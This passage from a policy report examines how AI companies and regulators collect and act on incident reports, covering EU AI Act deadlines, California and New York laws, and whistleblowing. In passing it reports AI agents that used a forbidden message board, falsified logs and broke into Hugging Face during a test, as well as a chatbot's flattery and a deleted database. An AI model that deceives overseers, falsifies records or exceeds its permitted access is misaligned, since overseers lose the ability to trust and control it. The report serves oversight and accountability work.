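When complaints rise, an engineer needs to know what changed just before. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a log of changes for investigators, and Sidhu and colleagues would also record who approved each change and what safeguards were in place. Such a log might have helped Anthropic's engineers explain the August 2025 complaints sooner.

Suppose a company makes 40 changes in a day, each to a different part of its traffic. If nearly all the new complaints come from phone users in one region, an engineer can start with the changes that reached those users. This works only if the complaints and the log of changes include the same details, such as product version and region.

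Users can help if they know what has changed. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to describe their known limitations. Anthropic opened an account on X to explain product decisions, and plans to post the same updates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But an announcement can lead people to blame an update for an ordinary bad answer. One remedy is to compare complaints from users who have the update with complaints from users who have read about it but have not yet received it.

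### Who can stop a release

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised that testers' doubts about a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch. This directly addresses how the company had misread the evidence. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to object, or who would decide if they disagreed with the product team. If every doubt blocked a launch, the company would also hold back many harmless updates. As a compromise, a doubt could delay the launch until someone had designed and run a test for it.

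Leveson's CAST method makes one person responsible for each recommendation. When Google's engineers and its import team both had reason to withdraw the faulty map data, it was unclear who was responsible for doing so. A named owner also needs the authority to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for the interim measures taken if a model's abilities exceed the company's safety thresholds, but a model that flatters people could stay well below those thresholds.

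Staff who disagree with a decision also need a safe way to report it. Anthropic gives employees three main channels for safety concerns, one of them anonymous, and xAI also accepts anonymous reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and discuss whether it should include contractors. That matters for chatbots because contractors often see the worst conversations. Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children, for example, applied to contractors as well as staff. However, covering contractors might require developers to set up extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for people they don't employ.

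California has since passed a law that protects whistleblowers at AI developers if their work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. Shane Jones would not have qualified, because he tested Copilot Designer in his spare time and reported violent and sexual images rather than a catastrophe. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that developers must also maintain internal reporting processes. Large developers must send staff who use these processes monthly updates on the investigation, which few customers receive when they complain.

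### Incident reporting in the European Union

Companies may soon have to report some incidents to governments. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to tell a national authority about any serious incident involving the system. High-risk systems include software for sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, and some safety components of products. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

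The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed to an incident. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure is involved. It can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and correct the problem. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

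While investigating, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. Such changes can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI's repair of a software service in July 2026 erased the agents' messages.

The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left that date in place but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. The preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems for uses such as hiring that are on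 the market by December 2027 will be covered only if the provider substantially modifies them.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, it will report to the EU's AI Office, which can inspect the company's premises, order it to keep documents and question its staff. The office could use those powers to find out who read a warning and what they decided, information missing from most of the cases in the earlier sections.

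Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The amendment did not postpone this duty. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 55 matters more for chatbots than Article 73 does, because it applies however the model is used.

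Another part of the amendment bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. If a system was not built to make such images but foreseeably does, its provider must have reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to "correct observed or reported misuse". A company that ignores complaints like those about Grok therefore risks breaking the law.

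### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
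- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million.

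New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred.

### Which incidents would have been reportable

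The table applies these laws to seven incidents from earlier sections, as if each law had been in force when and where the incident happened. No authority has ruled on any of these cases.

| Incident | EU Article 73 | EU duty for powerful models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably not | Only if it led to serious harm | No |
| Adam Raine's death | Probably not | Yes, if ChatGPT probably contributed | No |
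| Tumbler Ridge | Probably not | Yes, if ChatGPT probably contributed | No |
| Grok's images | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Replit's deleted database | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Claude's three faults | Probably not | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably | Possibly |

Article 73 covers almost none of these incidents because general-purpose chatbots and programming tools are not usually high-risk systems. The American laws exclude most of them because too few people died. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which left eight victims dead and more than 20 injured, falls well below California's threshold. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also object to the omission of disinformation and discrimination.

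The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest incident to classify under the American laws. Nobody died, but the agents used a forbidden message board and falsified some of their logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have to decide whether the agents' behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's staff received an alert about the message board on 27 June. If the agents' behaviour qualified as a reportable incident and staff had recognised that the same day, California's deadline would have been 12 July, the day before the break-in ended. New York's would have been 30 June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the responders did not think the alert serious enough to stop the test, so they would probably not have filed a report under either law.

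All these deadlines depend on someone at the company recognising the incident. Suppose Article 73 had covered the pharmacy chatbot and the wrong dose had seriously harmed the child whose parent complained. If the company became aware of the harm when a support agent opened the complaint on day 11, its report would have been due on day 26. By then the company had fixed both versions of the prompt. The law would not have shortened the nine days before anyone noticed the mistake.

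### Whether a government report would reach the model team

A legal duty to report incidents can help a warning pass between teams in a company. The legal department has to question engineers to describe an incident and its likely cause. Article 73 also requires the provider to correct the problem, so someone must eventually tell the people who can fix it. California's law has a weaker effect because a company could write its report without telling the team that trains the model.

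The connection is weaker still when the deployer and developer are different companies. Article 73 requires the deployer to file a report if it sells the high-risk system under its own name. The AI Act also requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to give the deployer the information and help it needs to comply. That agreement covers what the developer tells the deployer, so the deployer might still not pass complaints on to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system, much like the centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed, that would send researchers' findings to every affected company. They suggest using it for incident reports too.

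Members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. A user's report could therefore go unread, as the thread about Sydney effectively did.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts the reports confidentially. This may encourage developers to be frank, but it also stops other companies from reading the reports and learning from them. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary each year. A developer whose model has a weakness that another company has already reported might wait months for the summary and then be unable to recognise the weakness in it.

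### What more feedback costs

Investigators need detailed logs of what people wrote to reconstruct an incident, but privacy rules encourage companies to delete them. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. Reports from relatives can also expose another person's private messages. The mother in Utah could describe her son's conversations with ChatGPT, but sending them to OpenAI would have disclosed what he wrote, perhaps without his consent.

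Broader reporting duties also create more work. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. If 20 developers each reported 1,000 faults a year, and an official spent half a day on each report, the authority would need about 45 people just to read them. Without enough staff, it would have to filter the reports and could lose important ones, as a company's support desk can. Brief first reports, with details only on request, would reduce the burden. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this approach, and also want people filing reports to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

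Organised users can distort a count of reports. Dai and colleagues warn of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. A campaign can also be sincere, like the protests that led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A company that restores an old version whenever complaints pass a fixed number would give control to whoever can recruit the most people. It could instead count people rather than reports, ask for the conversation behind each report, and have staff read a random sample before acting.

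Groups also differ in how readily they complain. If a fault affects two groups equally but 2% of one group report it and only 0.5% of the other, it will seem four times as common in the first. Researchers have developed statistical corrections for unequal reporting, but these depend on assumptions about people who don't report. A company can check those assumptions by reading random conversations from both groups, though this further reduces users' privacy.

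Finally, every report creates a record that may later appear in court. The reporting laws make it riskier to ignore a known incident, but their deadlines also give companies a reason not to find out about one. Requiring companies to check regularly for certain harms would remove some of the advantage of not knowing. But legislators would have to name those harms in advance, and in 2024 few would have thought to include flattery.

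### Evidence that any of this works

The best evidence for collecting public reports comes from outside AI companies. Doctors and officials first learned of several vaccine side effects through the US system for reporting them. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and Dai and colleagues credit it with helping drivers organise and with influencing legislation. Mozilla asked volunteers to record YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

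Outside projects also tend to run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that also collected data from gig workers, no longer exists. A developer can afford to keep a reporting system running but can ignore the results or keep them secret.

For chatbots, the evidence is mostly retrospective. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The analysts concluded that someone could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. The release came about ten months before OpenAI's executives received the strange emails. But the analysts already knew what to look for, and although the posts showed how people were using ChatGPT, they didn't show how many of them it harmed.

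The companies' own remedies are harder to judge. Anthropic's repair times in 2025 and 2026 can't show whether its feedback improved, because the faults differed in kind and the slowest reversal involved a deliberate choice. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many launches it has blocked because of testers' doubts. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, but it was also a new model, so it is unclear whether the new sycophancy tests caused the improvement.

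A company could test, at little cost, how well its support desk routes complaints. It could write 50 realistic complaints about known faults, send them in without warning the staff, and count how many reached the right team within a day. If 20 did, the true rate would probably lie between 26% and 54%. The company could then change its triage and send another 50. No AI developer appears to have published the results of such a test.
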